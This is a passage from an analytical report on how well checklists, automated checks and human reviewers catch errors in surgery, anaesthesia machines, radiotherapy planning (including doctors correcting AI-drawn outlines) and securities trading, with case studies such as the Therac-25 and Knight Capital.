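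The researchers also recorded six basic safety measures, including the use of a pulse oximeter and antibiotics given at the right time. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so they still missed at least one for 43% of patients.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that complications fell for more than one reason. At one of the lower-income hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A reminder could plausibly have this effect, since earlier research had found that well-timed antibiotics prevent between a third and nearly nine-tenths of such infections. Without that hospital, overall complications would have fallen less, from about 10.0% to 7.2%. At one of the richer hospitals, teams were already carrying out all six measures for 94% of patients.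 That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The cause there was either the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or something other than the checklist.

### The mandate in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared records from 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after. The first period covered 109,341 procedures and the second 106,370.

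Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications hardly changed.

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, all patients | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Four hospitals in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Four hospitals in lower-income countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
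| Ontario, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% | not given | not given |

People who had promoted the checklist did not welcome the result. Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, who had worked on the eight-hospital study, helped write a response published by Longwoods. They objected to the later study's method and conclusions and feared that publishing it would do patients a disservice.

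### Why the two results differ

Too few patients cannot fully explain the difference between the Ontario and eight-hospital results. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals, but not a small benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about one fewer death per 1,700 patients, or some 60 fewer in three months. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take roughly 300,000 operations in each period, almost three times as many as Ontario had. Small numbers are a worse problem in the eight-hospital study. In its four richer hospitals, the fairest comparison with Ontario, about 18 patients died before the checklist was introduced and 11 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce.

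Low baseline risk is another possible explanation. About 61% of the Ontario patients had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, and few such patients die with or without a checklist. But emergency patients in Ontario died three times as often as patients in the eight hospitals had before the checklist, and their death rate fell by only 9%. Low risk may still matter, because hospitals that already do the basic things well have less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, only the poorer hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

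The studies also counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues had staff looking for them full time, whereas Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative codes, which they admit are a poorer measure. The odds of a coded complication after day surgery more than doubled once hospitals introduced the checklist. The checklist is unlikely to have caused that, so the Ontario complication figures are somewhat suspect, though deaths are much harder to miscount.

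Some of the improvement in the eight hospitals might have happened anyway, since surgical results tend to get better over time. Haynes and colleagues reply that the study lasted less than a year and that American surgical results barely changed in 2007. They also considered whether people worked more carefully because they knew somebody was watching. Data collectors observed 37.5% of the operations, and allowing for their presence did not change the result. But the teams at the other operations filled in the data sheets themselves, so they too may have known about the study. In Ontario, improvement over time would have made the checklist look better than it was, so it cannot explain why Urbach and colleagues found so little benefit.

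A stepped-wedge trial deals with such trends much better. Departments start using the checklist one after another in random order, so at most times some have it and others do not. Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a trial of this kind in two Norwegian hospitals in 2015. Complications fell, but deaths across the two hospitals did not fall significantly. The fall in complications makes it hard to attribute the whole benefit in the eight hospitals to a trend. It does not rule out extra effort by staff, who knew whether they were using a checklist.

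Systematic reviews depend on the quality of the studies they include. In a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies, cited by Urbach and colleagues, the risk of death was 43% lower with a checklist and the risk of complications was 37% lower. But pooling does not remove a weakness that all the studies share, and hospitals with good results are more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and could each have published a success, but three had significantly more. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), among the newest reviews, covers all three pauses. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues note in it that acceptance of the checklist remains limited in developing countries. If the eight-hospital results hold more widely, the checklist would save the most lives in those countries.

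### Ticked boxes and completed checks

The remaining explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the form without always making the checks. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* questions such figures. The province did not require formal team training before hospitals began to report.

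Studies at other hospitals support that doubt. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched operations at an American children's hospital and found that teams often skipped items in the checks before the first cut, although the hospital's records showed full compliance. Airline pilots do much the same when they answer a checklist item without looking at the switch. After one Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

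In the Dutch figures, patients whose teams completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced. The odds were much the same as before where teams completed it only partly, and 57% higher where they did not complete it. The lack of a checklist cannot explain that increase, because patients in the earlier period were treated without one too. More likely, teams skip the list when a patient is bleeding heavily or about to die, which weakens the evidence that completion itself saves lives. Records from a neurosurgical centre in Nepal fit this explanation. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff there did not fill in the form for 38% of emergency operations and held the time-out in only 67% of them.

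Poor adherence is therefore a plausible reason for the Ontario result, but nobody measured adherence there by direct observation. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found a large benefit had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list that ran from before the operation to discharge. The evidence supports programmes like these better than simply requiring staff to fill in a form.

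### Remembering steps in an emergency

If a patient's heart stops during surgery, the team must carry out many steps that they have learned but seldom use. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues tested whether a written list helps. Teams from three American hospitals handled cardiac arrests, massive bleeding and similar crises in a simulated theatre. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. According to *Study surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises* (Becker's ASC), 17 teams completed 106 scenarios and missed 6% of the steps with checklists, compared with 23% without.

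This is a large effect from a randomised comparison, although the study measured steps completed in a simulator rather than patients saved. The checklist helped teams remember what to do. The researchers knew which steps were right and listed them, so a team succeeded if it read a step and carried it out.

A supervisor looking for an unknown fault has a harder task. A list can say "check the breathing system for leaks", but the person must also know how to do the test and recognise a bad result. The chance of finding a fault is roughly

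chance that the person makes the relevant check × chance that the check, once made, reveals the fault to them.

Suppose an anaesthetist makes a certain check 70% of the time and, when they do, recognises the fault 40% of the time. They find 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of such faults. A checklist that ensures they always make the check raises this to at most 40%, so they still miss at least 60%.

### Planted faults in anaesthesia machines

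In 1982, Buffington and colleagues planted five faults in a standard machine at an anaesthesia meeting and asked 190 people to find them. Participants found 2.2 faults on average. Only 3.4% found all five, and 7.3% found none (Withiam-Wilson, 1991, *FDA Pre-use Equipment Checklist Spurred by Accidents, Studies*).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a checklist for anaesthesia machines in 1987. It had 24 steps for the start of the day and 11 to repeat between patients. March and Crowley (1991) tested it on 188 anaesthetists, some of them still in training, using two sets of four faults. Each anaesthetist first used their own method to check a machine with one set of faults, then used the FDA checklist on a machine with the other set. *Pre-Anesthesia Checklists To Improve Patient Safety* (Auerbach, Murff and Islam) reports that participants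 found only about one fault in four. The checklist raised the detection rate for one fault affecting the nitrous oxide supply from 43% to 65%, but it did no better than the anaesthetists' own methods for the other seven.

The FDA later cut the list to 14 steps because many clinicians found the first version too long. Manley and Cuddeford (1996) ran a similar test of the new version with 22 people at one site. About half found fewer than half the faults, with or without the list. A test with so few people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

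Auerbach and colleagues point out that the anaesthetists' own methods may have resembled the FDA's, which would make the list look less useful than it is. But that would not explain why both methods found so few faults. One possible reason is that modern machines seldom fail, so anaesthetists get little practice at recognising faults. The participants knew they were being tested, so they would probably find even fewer faults in routine work.

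Experience does not seem to help people find faults. At a later American meeting, people with up to two years in anaesthesia found an average of 3.7 of five planted faults, while those with more than seven years found 2.3. Years of working with machines that work properly may teach people not to expect a fault, though older anaesthetists may also have learned on different equipment.

Training helps more. Withiam-Wilson mentions early results from a study in which a brief session almost doubled the number of faults people found, but only to about half of them. In Ottawa, first-year trainees who had a lecture and a two-hour practical session found 80% of ten planted faults three weeks later. Final-year trainees who had only the lecture found 64%. The assessor knew which trainees had attended the session, which may have affected the scores. Most of the missed faults belonged to steps the trainee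 had forgotten, so a checklist might have helped. But in March and Crowley's test, people had the checklist and still missed most of the faults. A checklist probably works best for someone who has already practised each test on a faulty machine.

None of these tests measured how many patients a better check would save. The FDA reviewed reports of anaesthesia deaths from 1984 to 1988 and attributed 27 to mistakes in using the equipment. It judged that a proper check beforehand might have prevented five.

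### What the machine's self-test leaves out

Many newer anaesthesia machines run an automatic test before use, which does not depend on the anaesthetist's memory or attention but covers only some of the possible faults. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in the United States describes guidelines from 2008 that list 15 items to check each day, eight of them again before each patient. It warns that the built-in tests do not cover every item and differ between machines. A clinician who sees that the machine has passed may not know what it tested.

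Paulsen (2012), in *Functional Test of the Ventilation and Breathing Circuits Will Detect Kinked Circuit*, explains that the automatic test mostly looks for leaks, so a blocked tube can pass because it can hold pressure as well as a clear one. Yang and Lewis (2014), in *Mask induction despite circuit obstruction*, describe a patient who received an anaesthetic through an almost completely blocked circuit after the automatic check had missed the blockage. Eng and Durieux (2012), in *Automated Machine Checkout Leaves an Internal Gas Leak Undetected*, describe a machine in which the fresh gas supply had come apart internally. No alarm sounded, and the staff had skipped the manual step that would have exposed the fault.

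After a ventilator failed because of damaged tubing, another group of clinicians tested whether the machine's self-test would detect such a fault. They made a small cut in the tubing of a valve and ran the automatic checks again. According to APSF's *Problems with Automated Anesthesia Machine Checkout*, the machine passed four of them, but the failure alarms came on as soon as the clinicians started the ventilator.

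Paulsen's remedy is to test the function the patient needs. The anaesthetist fits a breathing bag where the patient's mask would go, switches on the ventilator and watches whether the bag fills and empties. This can reveal a blockage that a leak test misses, even if nobody anticipated that fault. British guidelines by Hartle, Anderson and colleagues require a similar test with two bags, after separate checks of the breathing system, vaporisers and ventilator.

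They also require a self-inflating bag within immediate reach wherever anyone gives an anaesthetic. Switching off a faulty machine is unsafe when the patient cannot breathe without it. The anaesthetist can squeeze the bag by hand, without electricity or piped gas, so it still works if every check misses a fault that then stops the machine.

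## Reviewing radiotherapy plans

About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy, usually from a linear accelerator, a machine that aims X-rays or electrons at the tumour. A wrong radiation dose may show no effect for weeks, unlike an anaesthesia machine failure, which usually changes the patient's condition within minutes. Clinics therefore rely heavily on finding errors before treatment starts. Software now outlines much of the anatomy, calculates the dose and controls the accelerator, while doctors, medical physicists and radiation therapists (who operate the machine) review its work.

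### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, an accelerator called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had sold an earlier model, the Therac-20, with mechanical interlocks, which prevent operation in unsafe conditions, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these devices with software.

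The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

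In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key quickly through the remaining fields. One part of the program had already treated her entries as complete and was setting up the beam for X-rays, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register the correction. Another part read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software never compared the two settings, and the screen showed "beam ready".

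When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the hospital's manuals did not explain. The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, probably because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measure it. The machine classed the fault as a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear with one key, and she pressed it. The patient should have received an absorbed dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested 16,500 to 25,000. He was getting up to fetch help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. In April, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

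Pressing the key was normal practice. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days, and the Tyler operator had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make such faults shut down treatment completely, but AECL had not yet done so. A full shutdown might have prevented the patient's second dose, but not the first.

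AECL had also weakened a useful check before the first machine went into service. The operator set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the console, and the computer compared the two. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the values with the return key, which meant the computer was comparing a number with its own copy.

The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison for the Therac-25 because it contained the same software error that killed patients in Texas. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there eventually traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the settings. Circuits separate from the software had kept the beam from coming on, so the error was only a nuisance in Chicago.

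AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. Engineers inspected the code after the 1987 recall. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, they found no faulty path in the functions that select the energy and spread the beam, but the code was too complex for them to be confident of this, so they added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. About 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

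### From scan to treatment

Radiotherapy treatment now involves far more software than the Therac-25 had. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate of about 270 steps between the first consultation and treatment, some 100 of them in planning.

| Stage | What the software does | Who checks | What can block an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Builds a three-dimensional image | Therapists confirm the patient's identity and position | Nothing automatic |
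| Outlining | Draws the organs and often the target | An oncologist corrects the outlines, and colleagues may review them | Nothing automatic |
| Prescription | Accepts the dose and the margins around the target | An oncologist approves the entries | Some systems reject values outside a set range |
| Planning | Chooses the beams and calculates the dose | An oncologist and then a physicist review the plan | Automated checks, mostly soft warnings |
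| First session | Sends the plan to the accelerator | Therapists pause to confirm patient and plan, and take images | The accelerator will not start if its settings differ from the plan |
| Every session | Controls the beam | Therapists watch by camera, and a physicist checks the record weekly | Interlocks cut the beam at a fault or at the set dose |

The interlocks keep the accelerator to the treatment plan, even if the plan is for the wrong side of the body. Finding that kind of error is mostly up to the people who review the plan, and the physicist is often the last of them to examine it in detail before treatment.

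### Errors that a check could catch and errors that it did

In *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, Ford and colleagues (2012) examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two American university clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been serious. For each of these, they judged which of 15 common checks could have detected the error. The physicist's review before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not help. A widely used test that measures the radiation from a complex plan before the patient arrives added little.

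These figures are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers find every detectable error. Even perfect reviewers could not have detected the remaining 3% with the planned checks. However, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, cite the same figures as errors that physicists and combined checks actually detected.

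Two studies of actual reviews give lower figures. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined 522 potentially severe near misses at one clinic. In 125 of them, a physicist had reviewed a plan containing an error that the review could have detected, and found it in 47 (38%). *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,599 incidents at another American provider, of which 710 were relevant to the plan check. The physics review had a detection rate of about 32%, one of the two lowest among the provider's checks.

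Incident records leave out errors that nobody found, so they overstate the proportion of errors that reviewers catch. But a physicist who spots an error and has it corrected in five minutes may not report it, which has the opposite effect.

A seeded-error test avoids both problems. Gopan, Smith and colleagues planted errors in treatment plans and gave them to physicists to review (*Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, 2018). The physicists found 67% of 113 errors, according to Nealon and colleagues. If each error is treated as a separate trial, the true rate probably lies between 58% and 76%. Oncologists did somewhat worse in a similar test of chart rounds, the meetings where they review each other's plans. They missed 45% of the simulated errors, according to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*.

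As with other seeded-error tests, the 67% is probably too optimistic for everyday work, and the 38% may be too pessimistic. The difference matters a great deal when plans go through several checks. Ford and colleagues found that on average four checks could have detected each serious incident. If each of four checks independently catches 38% of such errors, 15% get past all four, compared with the 3% that perfect reviewers would miss.

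### What automated checks add

In American professional guidance, one report lists 135 items for a physicist's first check of a plan and another lists 44, according to *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*. Many of these items only require comparing a number in one system with the same number in another, which a computer can do without lapses in attention. Gopan and colleagues' near-miss study estimated that automated checks could have found 29% of the events at the clinic and 64% of those in an international collection. Both figures count errors that a check could have caught, whether or not it would have in practice, but this matters less for a program that makes the same comparison every time.

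Fixed rules can catch a mismatch between two records. To catch unusual values, some developers have built programs that learn which settings usually go together. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* describes a test of such a program at several centres. The researchers planted errors in 5% of the plans, such as a treatment table turned by 10 degrees. Neither approach can tell whether an ordinary prescription belongs to a different patient unless another record contradicts it.

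One clinic used automatic checks for six years and concluded that it still needed a standard plan document and a checklist. Its account, *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, also compares several similar programs from other clinics. Most run only when somebody starts them, and none of the programs it describes forces the planner to correct a problem before continuing.

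### A checklist for plans that software has made

Nealon and colleagues tested whether a purpose-made checklist helps people review radiotherapy plans produced entirely by computer. They used the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that outlines the anatomy and designs the treatment. They built the 90-item checklist from professional guidance and their earlier analysis of how the program could fail.

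Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the ten contained a planted error, such as treatment of the wrong side or a dose set too high or too low. After a two-week break, the physicists reviewed ten more plans with the checklist. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it, a statistically significant difference.

The paper also gives separate detection rates for the two kinds of error that physicists had the most trouble detecting. If each physicist met each kind of error once per round, as the design implies, the results for the other three can be calculated by subtraction.

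| Planted error | Found without the checklist | Found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose set too high or too low | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Target not properly covered | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Other three kinds together | 21 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| All | 27 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The whole gain came from two kinds of error that physicists often overlooked. The checklist made no difference for errors they already found easily. A reminder should work this way, but practice could have had a similar effect. Everyone used the checklist in the second round, after becoming familiar with the program's reports, and the paper acknowledges that this may have improved the result.

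The second experiment removed the practice effect by assigning trainees at random. The physicists had complained that the list was too long and repeated their normal checks, so the team cut it to 18 items specific to automatic plans. Six trainees used it and found 21 of 30 errors (70%), while eight worked without it and found 21 of 40 (53%). The p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper gives the average without the list as 2.9 errors found per trainee, but 21 errors among eight people is 2.6, and only 2.6 fits the p-value. Using 2.6, the list's true effect could be anything from about 2 percentage points fewer errors found to 37 points more.

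Dropouts, all from the checklist group, also weakened the random assignment. If the least committed trainees left, those who remained may have been more careful reviewers with or without a checklist. The checklist also did little to help trainees find the hardest error, a target that was not properly covered. Only one of the six trainees with the checklist noticed it, and none of the eight without the checklist did. Trainees often find it difficult to see where a target that includes lymph nodes should end, and a checklist item does not teach them how. Anaesthetists had the same trouble with checklists for their machines.

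Both experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in everyday work. Half the plans contained an error, so reviewers soon learned that errors were common. More importantly, the checklist and the planted errors came from the same failure analysis. The results therefore apply to errors the designers had foreseen, and a checklist may even distract reviewers from unforeseen ones. The paper also does not report how often reviewers objected to a correct plan. Still, the reviewers said the checklist did not make a review take longer, so even a modest gain would take little extra time. There is much more evidence on the surgical checklist, but it measures harm to patients, not how well a checklist helps people find faults in a computer's work.

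### What a second physicist would add

A clinic could instead ask two physicists to review each plan without a checklist. In the first experiment, one physicist missed 13 of 40 errors, or 32.5%. If a second physicist missed errors at the same rate and independently of the first, both would miss 10.6% of errors (0.325 × 0.325).

The table shows why that is too optimistic. Three-quarters of the physicists missed the wrong dose, so two physicists would both miss it 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. They would both miss the poor coverage 25% of the time, and each of the three easier errors about 1.6% of the time. Averaged over the five kinds of error, they would both miss 17%.

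Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder for everybody to spot. Shared training and screens would probably raise the share that both miss. One physicist with the checklist missed 12.5% of errors, compared with an estimated 17% for two physicists without it. Practice may explain some of that difference, but the comparison suggests that a clinic should find out which errors its reviewers miss before it pays for a second review of the same kind.

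Clinics could measure the value of a second check from their own error records. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic that records whether the initial physics check or the first weekly check found each error. The weekly check can find only errors that the initial check missed, so the errors it finds are direct evidence of what it adds. However, the patient has usually started treatment by the time of the weekly check.

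### When the wrong number makes the plan look right

A fully automatic planning program still needs a person to enter what the doctor wants. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would later notice a wrong entry. Some of the same researchers had worked on the checklist, but in this study five physicists reviewed plans in their usual way, without a special checklist. Five of the 20 prostate plans they received had a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both.

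The margin is the few millimetres that the software adds around the target, because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position. The clinic's standard was 4 millimetres at the back and 6 in all other directions. In four plans, the researchers entered 3 millimetres in every direction. The program accepted this because its permitted range has to allow for unusual patients.

A margin that is too small can leave the edge of the tumour underdosed if the patient moves. Calculated with the standard margins, the minimum useful dose around the prostate in these plans would typically have been 56.2 gray, below the required 57. But the program calculated coverage with the margin that had been entered, so the plans passed. The wrong entry had changed both the treatment and the measurement that should have exposed the error, much as the stuck gauge at Buncefield kept the alarm from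 sounding.

The physicists detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The detection rate is based on very few plans. The paper's text refers to three wrong prescriptions, but its list of plans contains only two.

Two of the five physicists did not comment on margins at all and so missed every margin error. The other three found all four errors, but of the 16 plans with correct margins, one physicist flagged 14, another 11 and the third six. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even the most accurate of the three would question about 37 correct plans for each wrong one, and colleagues would soon stop taking the objections seriously.

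Their mistakes were understandable, because a margin surrounds an irregular three-dimensional shape and is difficult to measure by hand on flat images. One physicist redrew the margin in other software, but two programs can produce slightly different shapes from the same instruction. The researchers tried adding "NonStandardMargin" to the outline's name and providing a reference outline for comparison, but neither made a difference.

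A checklist would probably have reminded the two physicists who forgot the margins, but it would not have helped the other three measure them. The participants first propose preventing the error by having the program fill in the clinic's standard margins and warn the user at once if somebody changes them. They also suggest an automated check of the margins. They rank warnings in the user guide last, because many people do not read it. The team is adding the standard margins and the warning to the program, but has not yet tested how well they work.

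The exact rates mean little because the study included only five physicists, all from one hospital. We can be more confident that a clinic should not count on this review to catch a wrong margin, since two of the five never checked.

### Correcting an outline that looks finished

An outline is harder to review than a number because there may be no single right answer. Some failures are easy to see. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers rejected 15.8% of oesophagus outlines in typical patients because the edges were badly irregular. An outline that is smooth and complete but several millimetres out is more dangerous. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) warns that such plausible outlines encourage automation bias.

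In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured how far doctors correct outlines drawn by software. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient again at each session, and software moves the outline of the target to fit the new image. A doctor then corrects the outline while the patient waits. In 213 treatment sessions for bladder cancer, the researchers looked for places where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 millimetres and a nearby landmark, such as a bone, showed where the edge should be. Thirteen doctors at a German hospital corrected both algorithms' outlines of these places, in random order and without knowing which algorithm had drawn each one.

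The starting outline influenced the doctors' corrections, which it should not have done if they had judged the image alone. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the truth also ended further from it. On average, 70% of the original deviation remained after correction, so an outline that was 10 millimetres out would still be 7 millimetres out. The share remaining ranged from 43% for the best physician to 100% for the worst. Doctors with at least two years' experience of outlining did somewhat better than beginners.

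This is strong evidence that the software influences the final drawing, because each doctor worked on the same images with different starting points. Carelessness may not explain all of this influence, since scans taken on the treatment machine are often blurred, and a doctor may reasonably leave an outline alone where the image does not clearly contradict it. The researchers also chose places where the algorithms disagreed most. Elsewhere in the target, the two algorithms typically differed by less than 2 millimetres, and the test areas were tiny, so the effect on the total dose would usually be small.

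Doctors often only partly correct the outlines they review, and this affects how wide the treatment margin needs to be. Adaptive treatment is attractive mainly because daily corrections let clinics use a smaller margin and spare healthy tissue. With a margin of 3 millimetres, 23% of the test areas would still have received less than 95% of the intended dose after the doctors' corrections, compared with 8% for a margin of 7 millimetres. A clinic that narrows its margins because a doctor reviews every outline is relying on these incomplete corrections.

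Doctors who correct AI outlines can agree more closely with each other without becoming more accurate. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two experienced oncologists outline 15 patients by hand and, two months later, correct outlines from a commercial AI program. With the AI, the overlap between the two oncologists' targets rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But against a reference that three experts had agreed on, the corrected outlines were generally no more accurate than the handmade ones for the target and the rectum. Two people who start from the same outline will tend to agree, including about its mistakes. The study was too small to prove that automation bias was the cause, and the differences in dose were not clinically important once planners had designed a new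 treatment for each set of outlines.

Software could show reviewers where it is least certain, as *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* suggests. This would help them find errors in the uncertain areas, but not errors the software made with high confidence. Clinics can also watch for signs that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations for radiologists, advises them to track how long corrections take and how closely the final outlines match the software's. If corrections get quicker and the match gets closer while the software stays the same, reviewers may be accepting outlines they would once have corrected. Easier patients could produce the same trend, so a clinic that sees it should slip some outlines with known errors into the queue and measure how much of each error remains after review.

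## Warnings, hard limits and kill switches in securities trading

A bank's computers can send a mistaken order to a stock exchange within seconds, whereas a physicist usually has time to review a radiotherapy plan before the first treatment. A trade is hard to undo once another firm has taken the other side. Traders supervise software that decides when and where to buy or sell, and nobody looks at most of its orders individually. Regulators therefore require automatic limits as well as supervision. Failures rarely injure anyone, but the financial losses are easy to count, and investigations of Knight Capital and Citigroup give unusually exact figures.

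### The path of an order

A trader selling a large number of shares types the order into an order management system, which compares it with preset limits. The system shows the trader a soft warning if the order exceeds a lower limit, and cancels the order with a hard block if it exceeds a higher one.

If the order passes, an algorithm splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders so that a big sale does not push the price down all at once. One common method spreads them over the day according to the share's usual trading volume each hour. A router then sends the child orders to exchanges.

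More controls apply while the algorithm is working. One might suspend an order if the share price moves too far after the order begins. Monitoring staff, who do not report to the trader, receive alerts about unusual activity. A kill switch cancels all the firm's unfilled orders. Exchanges also limit the size of single orders and can halt trading in a share whose price jumps. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

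None of these stops returns the firm to where it started, because completed trades stand. The firm may own shares it never wanted, or have sold shares it does not own and must now buy, and it loses money if prices move the wrong way. Stopping halfway through a hedge, a trade meant to offset another risk, also leaves the firm exposed. A firm with no open orders is therefore safe only from new mistakes.

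### What the American and European rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule's text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011). The European Union's counterpart for algorithmic trading is RTS 6, a technical standard set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU.

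| Subject | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits | Reject orders above preset price, size, credit or capital limits, and apparent duplicates | Block orders outside price, value and volume limits, and cap the number of messages |
| Emergency stop | Not mentioned | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff get immediate reports of completed trades | The trader and an independent risk function monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
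| New software | Not mentioned | Tests away from the live system, preset limits and approval by a designated person |
| Yearly check | Documented review, and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment and stress tests, with a report that internal auditors check and senior managers approve |

RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches a trading system off after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it on again. A firm may release an order that a limit has blocked only in exceptional cases and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot lift the block alone.

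Neither rule specifies how high a limit should be. The American rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and RTS 6 refers to orders of "uncommonly large" value. One figure would hardly suit both a global bank and a small broker, but a firm can therefore have every required control and still set its limits too high to stop much.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

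The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code for it. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused the flag, or order marker, that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

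When Knight installed the new code in late July, a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when a parent order was complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own.

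Knight's staff had an early warning. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for unmatched trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was weaker than a soft warning because it worked only if the person watching remembered it.

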